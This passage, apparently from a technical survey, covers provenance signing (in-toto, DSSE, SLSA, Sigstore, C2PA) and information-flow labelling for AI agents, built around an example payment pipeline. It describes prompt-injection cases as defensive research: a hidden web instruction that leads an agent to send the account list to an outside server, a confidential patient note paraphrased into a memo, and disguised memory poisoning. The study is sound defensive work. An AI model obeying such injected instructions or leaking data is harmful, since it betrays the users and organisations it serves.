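Suppose the model's response contains the command `python extract.py invoice.pdf payee.csv`. If a child of the agent's process starts Python with the same arguments 200 milliseconds later, ancestry, arguments and timing all connect the event to the agent. If the script opens an old settings file two seconds after that, only ancestry does. The nightly import program is not a descendant of the agent's process and runs long after the time window has closed. Cui and colleagues note that the AgentSight paper doesn't specify how to follow a written file to a later, independent reader, and they regard the two systems as complementary.

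After matching the events, AgentSight gives the combined trace to a second language model, which looks for signs of trouble. In one case study, a developer's agent had to download and build a program. The project's README directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because sending that list made no sense as part of the task. Agent-Warden's marks alone could not support this conclusion because they contain neither the task nor the hidden instruction.

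Timing and matching names are circumstantial evidence, so the three signs together do not definitively establish cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues state that they do. If one agent process has several model requests open at once, two responses that mention payee.csv may arrive within the same half second. A script can also build a file name that never appears in any response, or wait a minute before acting. The resulting links are therefore inferred rather than observed, in K-Dense's terms.

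Bühler and colleagues point out that model judges, such as AgentSight's second model, can miss details, give different answers on different runs, and be misled by hostile text in the material they read. AgentSight's trace contains such text whenever it has recorded an attack. The evaluation included one attack and gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary work. AgentSpy instead applies fixed rules to system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. Its general rules detected four of five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they can't recognize a harmful action that uses only permitted files and servers, such as writing a fraudster's account number to payee.csv.

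In Zhang's Agent libOS, the software that runs the agent links each model call to the resulting operations as they happen, which removes the need to guess which response caused an action. The links cover only operations that go through that software, so they would not include the nightly import program's operations.

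## Binding the record to the file

A recorder may correctly note that the second agent wrote payments.csv, but someone may change the file or the record before the third agent reads the file. Including the file's digest in a signed record reveals either change. Software developers did this before AI agents existed, and several proposals for agents reuse their formats.

### A signed statement for payments.csv

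One common format comes from in-toto, a project for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with four fields. A statement for payments.csv might look like this, with shortened digests and with short labels in place of the web addresses that identify the two types:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [
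    {"name": "payments.csv", "digest": {"sha256": "a3f0...7d12"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "example-file-step-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "step": "combine",
    "agent": "second-agent",
    "inputs": [
      {"name": "payee.csv", "sha256": "e94d...21f8", "link": "observed"},
      {"name": "ledger.csv", "sha256": "77c2...b90e", "link": "observed"}
    ],
    "finished": "2026-12-01T09:20:00Z"
  }
}
```

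- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists the files that the statement is about. Software matches them by digest alone. The name is optional, so a renamed copy still matches.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claims that follow, so that a program knows how to read them.
- `predicate` contains the claims themselves. The fields here are invented for the example.

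The digest of payee.csv matches the one the harness logged after the extraction script ran. If the extraction has its own signed statement, a program can use that digest to find the statement and trace payee.csv back to invoice.pdf.

A subject can have several digests from different algorithms, and in-toto accepts a match on any one of them. This can be dangerous if one algorithm is weak. With MD5, for example, an attacker can prepare two different files with the same digest, get a signature for one and then substitute the other. The specification therefore requires the producer and the consumer to agree on which algorithms are acceptable.

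The statement has no signature of its own. It goes into an envelope in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* lays out:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `payload` | The statement, in an encoding that uses only ordinary text characters |
| `payloadType` | The type of the payload, here `application/vnd.in-toto+json` |
| `signatures` | One or more entries, each with the name of a key (`keyid`) and a signature (`sig`) |

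According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers the type and the payload together with their lengths. For a statement of 640 bytes, the signer would sign a string that begins like this:

`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 640 {"_type": ...`

The type is part of the string, so an attacker can't take bytes that someone signed as one kind of message and present them as another. The lengths fix where each part ends. The verifier checks the exact bytes it received before interpreting them, so it doesn't matter if two programs might space the same statement differently. The `keyid` is not part of the string, so anyone can change it. A verifier can use it to look up a key but has to decide separately which keys to trust.

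### Build provenance

A company that invents its own predicate also needs its own software to read it. For software builds there is a standard one, from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its fields would fit the extraction script reasonably well:

| Field | Meaning | For the extraction script |
|---|---|---|
| `buildType` | The general procedure | Run a Python script on one document |
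| `externalParameters` | Inputs that a user or other outsider chose | The invoice's web address |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the build platform chose | A memory limit |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact files that the build needed | Digests of invoice.pdf and extract.py |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the build and wrote the record | The company's harness |
| `metadata` and `byproducts` | Times, logs and similar details | Start and finish times |

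SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so the record must include them and the verifier must check them. In its example, a build takes the branch name "main" as a parameter. That name can later point to different code, so the dependency list also gives the exact version it pointed to during the build. A web address has the same problem, since it can return a different invoice the next day.

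SLSA requires only a best effort to make the dependency list complete, even at the stricter Build Level 3. If a file is missing from the list, an auditor can't conclude that the script never read it.

The builder is everything a verifier must trust to run the build and record it honestly, including the hardware and the people who operate it. Verifiers must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, Google can sign for Google Cloud Build, but GitHub can't. In the payment example, the company could accept the harness's signature on the extraction record and reject one from the agent that requested the extraction.

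An agent's session fits this format less well because its steps aren't fixed in advance. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) notes that in-toto and SLSA record who performed which step on which inputs, but not the many intermediate states that AI-assisted programming produces.

### Hash chains and public logs

If someone deletes one signed statement, the others remain valid. A hash chain can reveal such gaps because each entry depends on the one before it. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose one for an agent's conversation history, intermediate results and other stored state. After each step, the software computes:

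H_new = SHA256(H_old ‖ σ ‖ result)

H_old is the chain's previous value, σ is the signature on the request that authorized the step, and ‖ denotes concatenation. Suppose three steps produce H₁, H₂ and H₃. If someone changes the result of the first step, recomputing the chain gives different values for all three, so the new H₃ doesn't match the stored one.

An attacker who can rewrite the whole record can change a result undetected by keeping the original signatures and recomputing every later value, because the signatures cover the requests but not the results. Deleting the end of the record is even easier, because H₁ and H₂ form a valid chain without H₃. Rajagopalan and Rao's statement that any unauthorized deletion breaks the chain holds only if the verifier gets the latest value from somewhere the attacker can't write.

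A public transparency log is one such place. Rekor, the log of the open-source signing project Sigstore, arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest for each entry, then one for each pair of digests, and continues until a single digest remains at the top. Any change to an entry changes the top digest, and about 20 digests are enough to prove that one entry is among a million. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Rekor regularly signs the tree with a timestamp, so an entry is evidence that some data existed before a certain time. Rekor's operator could still forge a timestamp over a short period, and misbehavior may go unnoticed if nobody outside Sigstore monitors the log.

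Sigstore uses this log to avoid long-lived signing keys, which owners can lose and attackers can steal. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer proves its identity by logging in with a provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated job can use a service account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to the public key.
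4. The program signs the file and discards the private key. The file's digest, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor.

The certificate has probably expired by the time anyone checks the file, so the verifier uses Rekor's timestamp to confirm that the certificate was valid at signing. The verifier must also check that the certificate names the expected signer, because a fraudster can get a certificate for their own account.

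If an attacker takes over someone's account, Fulcio will issue the attacker certificates for it. Fulcio publishes every certificate it issues, so the account's owner can find any they didn't request, but Sigstore relies on the owner to check. Publishing also reduces privacy, because a certificate can contain an email address, and a company may not want the public to see which of its accounts signs payment files and when.

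### Inside the file, beside it or in a registry

The record can be part of the file, sit in a second file next to it, or go into a registry that programs search by digest. These options differ in what happens when someone copies, converts or edits the file:

| Event | Inside the file | Beside the file | In a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or renaming | The record travels with the file | People and programs easily leave it behind | A search by digest still finds it |
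| Converting to another format | The converter may drop it, and if not, its digest no longer matches | It describes only the old file | A search for the new file finds nothing |
| Editing | Its digest no longer matches, unless the editor writes a new record | Its digest no longer matches | A search for the edited file finds nothing |

Putting the record inside the file changes the file's bytes, so the digest has to leave out the part of the file where the record sits. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works this way for photos, video, audio and PDFs. Its signed manifest can record what created the file, which edits followed and which earlier files went into it. An editing program that supports C2PA adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as part of the history. Rajagopalan and Rao report that Google, OpenAI and Adobe adopted version 2.1 in 2024.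 They also point out that C2PA covers a model's output but doesn't protect its input.

If invoice.pdf has a valid manifest, the company can tell who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A fraudster can sign an invoice too, so the company still has to check that the signer is its supplier. The manifest covers only the PDF. A CSV file has no separate space for metadata, so when the script extracts payee.csv, the company needs a new statement that lists the digest of invoice.pdf as an input.

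A registry is probably the better choice for the payment files if the agents can reach it. It returns "no record" both for a file that somebody edited and for one that nobody ever recorded, and a cautious company can refuse both.

Matching by digest also means identical copies share a record, wherever they come from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a package that its publisher signs with Sigstore and uploads to two registries. Both copies have the same signature, so it can't be used to tell which registry a copy came from.

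A similar problem arises if someone copies last month's payments.csv into this month's folder. Its digest and signature are still valid, so the third agent could pay everyone twice. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, warns that evidence can be authentic and still be out of date or belong to another version. To prevent this, the statement could include the payment period. The third agent's harness could then compare that period with the current one and keep a list of the files it has already paid.

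### Connecting agent sessions to a code change

A commit, which is a saved set of changes in a version-control system such as Git, names an author but not the model, tools or instructions behind the change. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose adding these in a signed in-toto statement. Both work at JFrog, which sells software registries.

In their main example, a developer uses a coding agent to limit how often clients can call an order service, and three sessions contribute to one commit. The harness saves a log of each session with its prompts, replies and tool calls. The commit doesn't exist while the agent works, so a temporary identifier connects the sessions until then. Once the developer commits, software outside the agent's control uploads the logs to a registry and signs a statement with the commit as its subject. The statement identifies some items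 more precisely than others:

| Item | How the statement identifies it | What a later check can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A digest computed by Git | Any change to the commit |
| Session logs | An address and a SHA-256 digest for each log | Any change to a log |
| Context files, such as coding guidelines | An address with an optional digest, or the full text | A change to the file, if the digest or text is there |
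| Models | The names of the model requested and the model used, if known | A different name |
| Tools | The name that the harness reports, with an optional version | A different name or version |

If the provider changes a model without changing its name, the statement will still pass every check. The digest of the coding guidelines identifies the version the agent received, but someone would have to examine the session or the code to find out whether the agent followed them.

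Programmers often rewrite their local commits before sharing them, and each rewrite changes the digest, so the statement no longer matches. Kainan and Hershman therefore suggest waiting to sign until the commit reaches the company's main branch. Their format also covers work that produces no code. For a customer support case, the subject can be the session log, and the payment company could use payments.csv as the subject.

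The format adds fields for the creator and creation time to the in-toto statement. These fields also appear in JFrog's *Evidence Payload*. Programs that follow in-toto's rules ignore fields they don't recognize, so other companies' software could verify the signature without displaying the evidence's creator. Kainan and Hershman describe only the design and report no results from using it.

### Signing tool calls

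An attacker could also leave payments.csv alone and alter the third agent's request to the payment tool. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, propose a signed manifest for every MCP tool call:

M = (M_u, M_m, τ)

M_u contains what the user can see, such as the task. M_m contains details from the model's side, such as the tool, its permitted scope and the policy that applies. The timestamp τ limits how long the manifest is valid. The software writes the fields in a standard form, checks them against the policy and signs them only if they satisfy every rule. Another check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and a Merkle log records each request that passes.

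In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of the expired, malformed, replayed and rule-breaking ones. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, even on small devices. A valid manifest shows that a request passed the policy and that nobody has changed the request since. If payments.csv already contained the fraudster's account number, the request would contain it too, and the signature would still be valid.

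*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes certificates that state what an MCP server may do, and authentication for every message. Each message has a timestamp, a number that the sender uses only once, and an HMAC, which is a code computed from the message with a secret key. The client remembers recent numbers and rejects repeats, so an attacker can't resend an old message. An HMAC can assure the client that a message came from the server, but both sides have the secret key, so either could have computed the code. Settling a later dispute between them about who sent a message requires a digital signature.

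The extension reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. It also prompts users to approve the flow of data between servers, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to authentication. The tests used MCP's December 2024 specification and models such as GPT-4o, and the rates may be quite different for current systems.

### Signatures from the hardware

An attacker who replaces the recorder with another program may be able to sign false records with the same key. Hardware attestation makes the replacement detectable because the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result.

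*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source tool that records the provenance of software builds. Kettle runs each build in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the computer's operator can't read it through software. At launch, the processor computes a digest of everything the virtual machine loads, including the kernel. After the build, Kettle writes a SLSA statement and puts the statement's digest into a report, which the processor signs with a key that traces back to AMD or Intel. If someone later edits the statement, its digest won't match the one in the report.

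The verifier has to know which launch digest to expect. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's virtual machine from its public source code and compute the digest. A valid report then shows that a known environment received certain inputs and produced certain outputs. The verifier still has to trust the chip maker, and someone with physical access to the processor may be able to defeat the protection.

The report also doesn't show that the inputs were harmless. In NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, the malicious library would have run inside the virtual machine with the rest of the build, and the report would still have been valid. A build can also run code that attacks the recorder in the same machine. For this reason, an earlier system that Arko and Asad describe confines the build to an inner sandbox. Adding one to Kettle is a longer-term goal.

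*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's actions. The signed hardware report covers the digest of an action's outcome, a fresh random number from the verifier and a measurement representing the model. The verifier accepted a correct report, flagged one with a different model measurement, and rejected an old report and a forged outcome. Sokolov ran these four cases on a software imitation of a security chip, so they demonstrate the protocol but not the protection real hardware would add. Many agents use a model on another company's servers, and attesting the user's own computer would not cover that model.

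### What is already in use

These methods are at very different stages:

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Adopted | in-toto statements, DSSE, SLSA build provenance, Sigstore and C2PA |
| Partly standardized | Remote hardware attestation, where the internet's main standards body has published the architecture and a token format, but the formats for results are still drafts |
| Early specifications | Agentic Process Evidence 0.1, and TRACE 0.2, a draft format for a signed record of an agent's run |
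| Research proposals | Signed MCP manifests and messages, hash-chained agent context, and Sokolov's hardware-backed action records |

Kettle is a working tool that combines formats already in use with commercial hardware, but it covers builds rather than agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues find that existing systems for agents usually do one or two things well, such as recording traces or enforcing rules on tool calls, but few combine several.

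Many organizations also don't give agents the separate identities that useful signatures require. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If all three payment agents signed through one account, a certificate would name the account but not the agent that signed.

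### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman caution that a signature does not make a statement true, and their own example unintentionally shows this. In its session log, the digest for a code file the agent has already written is the SHA-256 of an empty file. The digest is presumably a placeholder, since the examples only illustrate the format, but a signed statement citing this log would pass verification.

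One remedy is to limit what each signer may attest to. Koch proposes a profile for each source of evidence, and software that rejects any claim outside it. For example, a testing tool can report that a test passed but can't establish that a person approved the change. The payment company could accept the harness's statement about which files the second agent opened, and require finance staff to sign approvals. Koch has tested this design on prepared scenarios but not in production. Such limits don't help when a trusted source makes a false claim within its profile, so important claims need a second, independent source.

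Publishing a record doesn't make it true. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* describes a system that records code changes on a public blockchain. Someone can fabricate a change before the system records it, and the blockchain will preserve the fabrication. The paper suggests adding in-toto attestations to address this problem.

A statement can also be true but incomplete. A session that never reaches the recorder leaves no log to sign, and Kainan and Hershman stress that a missing record must not count as a pass. The company could look for such gaps by comparing the records from two recorders. If the kernel's record shows five writes to payments.csv and the harness signed statements for only four, someone should investigate the fifth.

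The DSSE envelope reveals edits, but it can't stop someone from deleting the whole envelope. The company should therefore pay only when there is a record of a passed check, so that deleting the record blocks the payment. If its rule is instead to pay unless there is a record of a failed check, an attacker can delete that record and the payment goes through. SLSA similarly advises that removing an optional field should never turn a refusal into an approval. An attacker could still delete records to delay payments, so the company also needs copies in a log or registry that the agents can't change.

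An agent with access to the signing key can sign anything, including a statement for payments.csv that leaves out payee.csv. This could easily happen in a harness such as K-Dense, where the agent's shell commands could read a key stored in an ordinary file. Kainan and Hershman keep the key and the logs outside the reach of the agent's tools. If a separate signing service holds the key, it has to write the statement itself from the recorder's events rather than sign whatever the agent submits. Sigstore's short-lived keys don't solve the problem, because an agent that can log in to the account that requests certificates can get a new key at any time. Only the recorder should have access to that account.

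## Keeping track of sources when a model rewrites them

The signed statement for payments.csv lists payee.csv and ledger.csv as inputs, but it doesn't show which numbers came from which file. Inside an ordinary program, security software can track data by marking it at the source and copying the mark whenever the program copies the data, much as Agent-Warden does for whole files. A language model has no step where software could copy the mark. It generates new text from many sources, and nothing in the output's bytes links a sentence to the source that shaped it.

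Searching an output for copied text won't find every source that influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a research memo. The agent's memo describes the diagnosis and treatment in new words, so the search finds nothing. A source can also change a decision without its text appearing in the output. Suppose an invoice has "overdue" printed across the top, and the second agent therefore puts that supplier in the first row of payments.csv. The invoice affected the order of the rows, but the word "overdue" isn't in the file.

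### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates the labels when software combines the data, and checks them before an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted.

A label can also be a set of people. If it lists everyone who may have written the data, the label for combined data is the union of the source lists. If it lists everyone allowed to read the data, the label for combined data is the intersection. For example, if finance and the auditors are allowed to read ledger.csv, and finance and purchasing are allowed to read invoice.pdf, only finance is allowed to read a file made from both.

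Nobody can tell reliably which inputs a model's answer depends on, so Costa and colleagues use the safe default: the answer gets the combined labels of everything the model read. This over-approximates, but it never leaves out a source. Here is how it works for the second agent:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for this month's payment file | Trusted | Trusted |
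| The agent reads ledger.csv | Trusted | Trusted |
| The agent reads payee.csv | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent writes payments.csv | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent reads finance's list of bank holidays | Trusted | Untrusted |
| The agent writes a reminder about the next holiday | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The reminder has nothing to do with the web, but it gets the same label as the account numbers. When the third agent reads payments.csv, its conversation becomes untrusted too. If the company allows payments based only on trusted data, the third agent can't pay anyone, including suppliers whose account numbers the finance staff typed in themselves.

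In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use the term "label explosion" for what happens when every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. They consider precise tracking through a model an open problem. Costa and colleagues mention a partial solution from Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates it from only those messages. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model did not read the other messages.

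Even the safe default doesn't prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. For example, if an agent emails the auditors only when a secret balance is negative, anyone who sees that an email went out learns something about the balance. Preventing such leaks would require blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

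### PACT's labels

A label with only two values also can't show where untrusted data came from. PACT, a system that Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, gives each value a label with three parts:

- **O**, the set of sources that contributed to the value
- **τ**, its trust level, which from highest to lowest is TRUSTED, USER, TOOL_OUTPUT or EXTERNAL
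- **B**, the obligations still open, meaning conditions that someone has to meet before the value can be used for certain purposes

When software combines two values, PACT merges their labels like this:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two pieces of data are combined, the result keeps every source and every open obligation from both. It takes the lower of their two trust levels, so combining data can never raise its trust.

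Take one row of payments.csv, with an amount from the ledger and an account number from the web. By default, PACT gives low trust to whatever a tool reads from a file, so suppose the company has configured its ledger tool to label amounts as USER. Suppose it also requires someone to confirm account numbers from the web with the supplier:

| Value | Sources | Trust level | Open obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
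| Amount | ledger.csv | USER | None |
| Account number | The invoice's web address | EXTERNAL | Confirm with the supplier |
| The whole row | ledger.csv and the web address | EXTERNAL | Confirm with the supplier |

The label for the whole row is correct, but it doesn't show that the amount came from the company's own staff. Labeling each value separately is more useful because a gate can then check the amount and the account number independently, as PACT does.

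Separate labels are easy to keep if a script copies the two columns. If the second agent's model writes the row, both values come from a conversation that contains both files, so the safe default gives both the merged label. PACT therefore tries to recover each value's source by looking for exact matches in earlier data, applying fixed rules, and using a language model for the remaining cases. For example, an amount that appears only in ledger.csv probably came from there. These inferred labels can be wrong, which could give an account number from the web too much trust, so PACT uses the lower trust level when the source is uncertain.

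A value becomes more trusted only when a procedure that the company has approved in advance issues a certificate for it. For instance, if the finance staff confirm the account number by phone, the procedure could certify it as a payment destination. The certificate would not cover other uses, and the web address would remain in the list of sources.

### Separating planning from reading

The merged label is a problem because the same model reads untrusted text and decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides these jobs between two models. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the first model works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, and an interpreter keeps untrusted data from changing them. The second model processes the untrusted text and has no access to tools.

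For the payment file, the steps might be to fetch each invoice, have the second model extract the account number, look up the amount in ledger.csv and write a row. A hidden instruction in an invoice can't add a step, because the plan exists before any model reads the invoice. The instruction could still make the second model return a fraudster's account number, so the system also needs a rule about where account numbers may come from.

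This design assumes the planner can work out the steps in advance. Fan and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models to compare it with their own system. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with attacks on them. CaMeL blocked every attack, but it completed only 11.3% to 30.9% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 20.6% to 60.8% for agents without a defense. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite a result from AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that change along the way, where CaMeL completed none.

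### Hiding only what would lower the label

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, shows the planner tool results unless they would lower the trust level of its conversation. It compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If the field is less trusted, FIDES stores its contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The second agent would see the amounts from ledger.csv, but with a name like `#payee_account_0` in place of an account number. It can use this name in a tool call, and FIDES inserts the real number when the tool runs. The number keeps its untrusted label without making the conversation untrusted. A policy can then treat the parts of a call differently, for example by allowing untrusted text in a message but not in the recipient's address.

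An agent that needs to know what a variable contains can open it, which lowers the trust level of the conversation, or have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about it. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. If the question is whether an invoice is really a credit note, a malicious invoice can cause a wrong answer but can't pass on an instruction. A company may decide to accept this much untrusted influence over an action.

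Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, safe default and policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

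The middle column shows the loss from label explosion. FIDES recovers part of that loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

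After reviewing the results by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without the policy and none on FIDES with it. The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, FIDES will show the contents to the planner. FIDES also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The tested version did not restrict the format of answers, so the test didn't measure how well that feature works.

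### Inferring influence after the fact

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues developed, doesn't restrict the agent. It uses the agent's log to work out which outside sources influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code. The log has to include tool calls, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint tries up to five tests:

1. **Planted codes.** When the agent reads a source, NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text. If the code turns up in the action, the source's text probably did too.
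2. **Shared text.** NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that the source and the action have in common and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. **Similar meaning.** Another model converts both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar. A similarity of 0.60 or more usually counts as a match.
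4. **Similar passages.** The same comparison runs on short passages, because one harmful sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long page.
5. **Removal.** If nothing matches, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

The second agent copies account numbers exactly, so the shared-text test should link them to payee.csv. Tracing the order of the rows would require the removal test, which relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate. The test removes only one source at a time. If two invoices contain the same hidden instruction, removing just one might not change what the agent does, so the test could miss the influence of both.

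Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. An outside source is supposed to influence the agent's action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. Most of its misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory. Most false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the source or contained facts that the model already knew.

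They also ran FIDES on TaintBench, where it flagged 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms. FIDES is meant to block risky actions, not to identify which source caused them, so this is not a fair test of its main purpose.

The main test used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7%, but that figure is hard to interpret because stronger models sometimes refuse the suspicious action. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as misses, since its labels are based on the expected behavior rather than what the agent did.

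NeuroTaint can't stop a payment because it runs only after the agent has acted. It could help the company choose which payments to review, though a review is less useful once the money has gone.

### Summaries, memory and messages

A label helps only while it stays attached to the data, and agents often separate the two.

One common case is a long conversation that no longer fits into the model's input. The harness has a model summarize it, then discards the original. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that in some popular open-source coding agents, this step can make text from an outside document look like an instruction from the user.

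The remedy is for the harness to record the speaker in a typed field that accepts only fixed values, such as "user" or "tool", and to store the message text separately. An invoice that reaches the agent through a tool then stays labeled "tool" whatever it contains. Dabirsiaghi tested four coding agents that already use such a field, and none of them misattributed content. For agents without one, a program can compare whatever the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the harness still has. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabeled 2% of the legitimate content.

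The typed field protects the messages that go into a summary. The summary is new text from a model, so it also needs a label. The safe choice is to merge the labels of everything it summarizes.

Source labels can also be lost when an agent stores text in long-term memory. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast on day one and includes it in a report on day four. If the labels existed only in the first session, the agent would have no record on day four of where the forecast came from. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text.

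Messages between agents can lose labels too. If the second agent tells the third that payments.csv is ready, the third agent's harness may record only that the message came from another company agent, not that some of the file's contents came from the web. The company could prevent this by listing a label for each column in the signed statement for payments.csv. The third agent's harness could then detect that the account numbers are still EXTERNAL. Wang and colleagues list tracking data across several agents as an open research problem.

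### Binding trust to the origin

Even if a memory system saves labels, an attacker may be able to get one changed. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways an untrusted item can come to look trustworthy:

- The agent rewrites it as a note of its own.
- A trusted tool repeats it.
- Several untrusted sources appear to confirm it.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, has a monitor outside the model that assigns each memory item an origin according to the channel it arrived through. The wording has no effect. The origin determines what the item may do:

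| Channel | What the item may do |
|---|---|
| The user, or an authenticated tool on an approved list | Cause actions such as payments |
| The agent's own writing | Inform the agent, but not cause such actions |
| Web pages, documents and other outside content | Cause no such actions, though answers may mention it along with its source |

An item made from other items gets the lowest trust level among them, so a model's rewrite of a web page is trusted no more than the page itself. A tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs are, because even a trusted tool may repeat what it received, and the monitor doesn't track what happens inside the tool.

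If an untrusted item suggests an account number, TMA-NM blocks the payment unless at least two independent trusted parties support that number, such as an internal supplier registry and the bank. Web pages don't count as support, even if ten of them list the same number. Without the required support, the user can still approve the payment. Each approval works once and covers one combination of tool, account number and amount, so nobody can change the account number afterward.

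Louck also modeled the design in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and checked it with TLC, a program that goes through those states one by one. The model had three memory items, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted parties. TLC checked all 3,270 reachable states and found none where an untrusted item caused an action without the required support. When Louck changed the model to decide by content instead, TLC found a violation in which the system stored an untrusted item, paraphrased it and then acted on it.

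To extend the result to larger systems, Louck used TLC to confirm that no single step can break a safety condition, even from states the system would never reach. Louck then gives a written argument for why the number of items and sessions doesn't matter. TLC checked only the small model, so the general result depends on that argument. Louck tested the actual software separately.

The proof assumes that the monitor labels every item correctly, that attackers can't impersonate a trusted channel, and that they don't control how the user gives approval. Louck argues that requiring two parties limits the damage if one trusted tool is compromised. But the two-party rule applies only to values from items the monitor has marked untrusted. If an attacker took over the supplier registry, the monitor would label its false account numbers as trusted, and TMA-NM would allow the payment without requiring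 a second party. Louck names a fully compromised tool as the main remaining risk.

In tests with eight models, direct attacks succeeded against an undefended agent 84% of the time, and attacks using the three disguises succeeded 68% of the time. None succeeded against TMA-NM, which also allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. This was partly to be expected, because a fixed rule makes the decision and the test supplied correct origins. A test with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, is more informative. The undefended agent acted on poisoned memories in 50% of runs, and the protected one in none. Rewriting did not remove the labels because the monitor keeps its own record of them.

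Louck also had a language model judge whether each memory looked malicious. At the settings that let all legitimate actions through, at least 25.9% of the disguised attacks succeeded. Stopping every attack required blocking everything. After an agent rewrites a harmful instruction in neutral language, the text may contain nothing to detect.

A baseline modeled on CaMeL and FIDES also failed in Louck's tests. Jiang and colleagues point out that this baseline treated everything in memory as trusted, so the result doesn't show that CaMeL and FIDES would fail if they kept the original labels.

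TMA-NM doesn't stop untrusted memories from biasing the agent's answers. Louck also doesn't cover memory shared by several agents, so the three payment agents would still need a way to pass origins to one another.

### Approving exact values

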